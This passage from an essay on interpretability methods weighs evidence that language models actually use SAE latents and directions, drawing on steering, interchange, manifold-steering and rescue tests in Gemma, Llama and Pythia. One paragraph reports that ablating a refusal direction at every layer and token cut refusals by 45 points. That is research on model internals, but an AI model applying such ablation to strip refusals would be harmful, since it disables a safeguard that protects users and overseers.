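In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this for two latents that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. The first fires more on the names of films, cities, songs and basketball players that the network can recall facts about, and the second fires more on names it can recall none about. Steering with the second makes the chat version of Gemma decline to answer questions, which suggests that the network uses this latent to detect when it lacks information.

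Che and Li reproduced the steering effect on 400 questions about unknown things. Pushing the activation along the unknown-entity latent's direction, by about twice the activation's own length, raised the share of questions that Gemma declined from 33% to 79%. They then changed the latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile, raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Setting it to the value that steering produces, which is higher than any natural one, raised the share by 12 points.

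The interchange test used 148 questions about unknown entities, each paired with a similar question about a known entity. Gemma declined to answer the unknown-entity questions 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the latent's value from each unknown-entity question into its partner reproduced 12% of this difference, or about 3.4 points. Copying values from the known-entity questions into their partners removed 7% of it. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

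Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. On 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the entire activation from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. So the information that helped Gemma was present at that token, but this latent did not carry it.

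Che and Li also tested a dense direction (the difference between the average activations for known and unknown things) and a set of 147 latents for grammatical agreement. For some of these they added a rescue test, in which they changed an earlier layer to alter the behaviour, then restored the later value and measured how much of the behaviour returned. The table gives the fraction of the natural difference that each test reproduced or removed. For rescue, it gives the fraction of the earlier change that the test reversed.

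| Tested | Copying in | Copying out | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement latents, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Copying the Llama direction in is nearly enough to make the network decline, but copying it out does little, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. The direction therefore behaves like b when the output is the larger of two values. The Gemma direction behaves more like b when the output is the smaller of the two.

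The single-latent results are strong evidence that neither latent alone determines whether Gemma answers, but weaker evidence that Gemma doesn't use them at all. If ten latents contributed equally and their effects added up, each would score 0.1 on both copying tests, close to what Che and Li found for the unknown-entity latent. Their 148 pairs are too few to distinguish such a small contribution from none.

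### Routes that ordinary text does not use

Large pushes are an obvious cause for concern, but smaller ones can mislead too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show this with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Each activation has four numbers, which feed three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

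u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses A if the sum of the units is above zero. Class A inputs produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 through u₁ and 0.5 through u₂. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score zero. No natural input activates u₃.

To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5, so the network chooses A as predicted. But the whole score comes from u₃, which class A inputs don't use, whereas the same edit to the second B activation works through u₁, which they do use. The researcher can't tell these cases apart from the output, but could by checking which units became active.

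Grant and colleagues also measured how far several methods move the activations of real language models away from their natural distribution. Adding average differences, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and interchange all shifted the activations. Interchange can do this because it combines natural values from different inputs, and the combination may never occur naturally. They don't conclude that all such experiments are invalid, since a shift that doesn't affect later layers doesn't undermine a claim about the output.

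*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific way interchange can mislead. Suppose an activation's first number is −2 for sentences about a man and 2 for sentences about a woman, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second number controls the verb. The network outputs "are" when this number is above zero and "is" when it is below zero. Both kinds of sentence have a singular subject, so their activations are (−2, −1) and (2, −1), and the network correctly outputs "is" for both.

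The direction halfway between the two axes is (0.71, 0.71). Copying its value from the woman's sentence into the man's moves the activation from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the network writes "are". This direction combines a number that carries information about gender with another that affects verbs. It therefore distinguishes men from women and controls the verb, so it passes the test for a feature that makes verbs depend on gender, even though the network has no such feature.

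Sutter and colleagues found similar combinations in real networks by training a map to make interchange succeed. In Pythia 1B, the map linked the subject's gender to the verb's number. In Llama 3.1 8B, it appeared to find a more plausible feature, for carrying a one in two-digit addition. Copying the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they ablated the two-dimensional space the map had found, Llama still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Ablating random spaces of the same size had about the same effect. Llama may have compensated for the ablation, but the result still counts strongly against the supposed feature.

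As a comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary agreement, where the verb actually depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. The direction that separated the inputs in that map also pointed towards the matching outputs. In the map for the misleading cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

This problem makes interchange succeed when it should fail, so it doesn't explain Che and Li's results for single latents, where interchange mostly failed. It is also less likely to affect fixed latents than a map trained to pass the test. Sutter and colleagues point out that an SAE could still combine two unrelated directions in one latent, and interchange might then overstate that latent's role.

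### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Steering also has to work reliably before it can support anything like Hacking's second step. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded with some latents. A latent for coffee in layer 18 fired on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. Steering with it changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and steering in the opposite direction removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. Steering with more abstract latents, for grief and for phrases such as "would have", also had the expected effects.

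Other latents had misleading labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin", apparently because it tracked the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues steered against it with a prompt about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". As with Watt's phlogiston, the intervention had a consistent effect but the description of what it acted on was wrong. Similarly, a latent labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences affected the word "exposure" in a passage about photography.

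The effect of steering also depended on its strength. Steering with a tennis latent at a coefficient of 1 changed Llama's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer. At 2, Llama wrote about tennis but then went on to other sports. Steering generally worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. Labels didn't reliably show which latent to use. Five latents in layer 18 had labels about coffee, but Ronge and colleagues could not tell them apart by testing them on words chosen to fit each label.

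These are selected examples, so they don't show how often steering fails. Some of the failures also concern the automatic labels, and a better label might fix them. Having to find a suitable steering strength is a more general problem. If researchers adjust the strength until the output fits the label, the fit is weaker evidence for the label. Hacking thought mature laboratory sciences partly vindicate themselves in a similar way, because their theories, instruments and data are adjusted to fit one another. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting the effect on another.

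### Predicted effects at natural strength

Some directions have the predicted effect at strengths the network normally produces. Che and Li also fitted a refusal direction, and setting it at one token to its average value for refused instructions raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. Their method can therefore detect an effect at natural strength.

Removing refusals required a broader edit. Setting the direction to its average for answered instructions at one token lowered refusals by only 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The network seems to use this information in many places, so ablating the direction in only one place would have made it look almost unimportant.

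The agreement latents in Pythia 70M are the strongest case in the table, and the only one in which SAE latents passed every test. Marks and colleagues had selected these 147 latents, from six places in the network, because they affected whether the network preferred singular or plural verbs. Che and Li tested them on nouns not used in the selection. For example, copying the latents' values from "The nurse" into "The nurses" should make the network prefer "is" to "are". On 232 such pairs, copying values in either direction accounted for about 95% of the natural difference in verb preference. The copied values occur in ordinary text, and changing them had the specific effect expected from the latents' role.

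This is good evidence that information about number passes through the part of the activations these latents describe. It doesn't show that each of the 147 latents is a feature, because other directions spanning the same subspaces could produce the same changes. The evidence is therefore equally consistent with a definite list of features and with the view that the network's real structure consists of subspaces.

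The result also depends on how researchers write the values into the network. When Che and Li copied values in by adding the latents' directions in the required amounts, they reproduced 95% of the natural difference. They then tried adjusting the activation until the SAE's encoder gave the requested values. This matched the values much more closely but reproduced only 80% of the difference, because later layers of Pythia respond to the activation, not to the values the encoder computes from it.

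### Steering along a curve

If some features are curved sets, part of the trouble with steering may come from pushing activations in a straight line. On the circle of days of the week, for example, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is close to the centre and far from any day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved activations from one day to another, along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the probability Llama gave to each day.

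Steering along the curve moved the most likely answer through the days in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that were not neighbours. Llama's probabilities also stayed closer to those it gives without intervention when steering followed the curve. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and on average the deviation was 2.8 times as large along the line.

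Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because the curve passes through average natural activations and the line doesn't. In a stronger test, Wurgaft and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with a natural sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The search was limited to 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve, so it could not have found a very different path outside them.

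These results support the prediction that moving along a curved set works better than pushing in one direction. But the straight lines tested ran between averages, not along the directions of SAE latents. The results also don't settle whether several straight features trace the curve by varying together, as Peng and colleagues suggest. To test that, researchers would have to change one of the proposed features while holding the others fixed, and check whether it has an effect of its own at natural values.

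### Steered behaviour as a created phenomenon

Claude's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge was a created phenomenon in Hacking's sense, a repeatable effect that presumably never occurred in such a pure form until researchers held the latent at an extreme value. On the weaker reading of creation, the experiment revealed a disposition Claude already had, because its later layers would produce talk of the bridge if pushed in this way. That disposition is a fact about the network, and an SAE helped researchers discover it. The same result would be an artifact if researchers took it as evidence that Claude ordinarily uses the latent to determine how it describes itself.

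Hall's experiment also needed unusual conditions, but the Hall voltage is proportional to the magnetic field, so physicists can use a measurement in a strong field to predict the voltage in a weak one. Neural networks contain thresholds such as ReLU, so their response may not shrink in proportion to the push, as in the first example with b. To connect a steered behaviour to the network's ordinary computation, researchers therefore have to reduce the push to values that occur naturally and check that part of the effect remains. Almost none of the effect remained at those values for the unknown-entity latent in Gemma.
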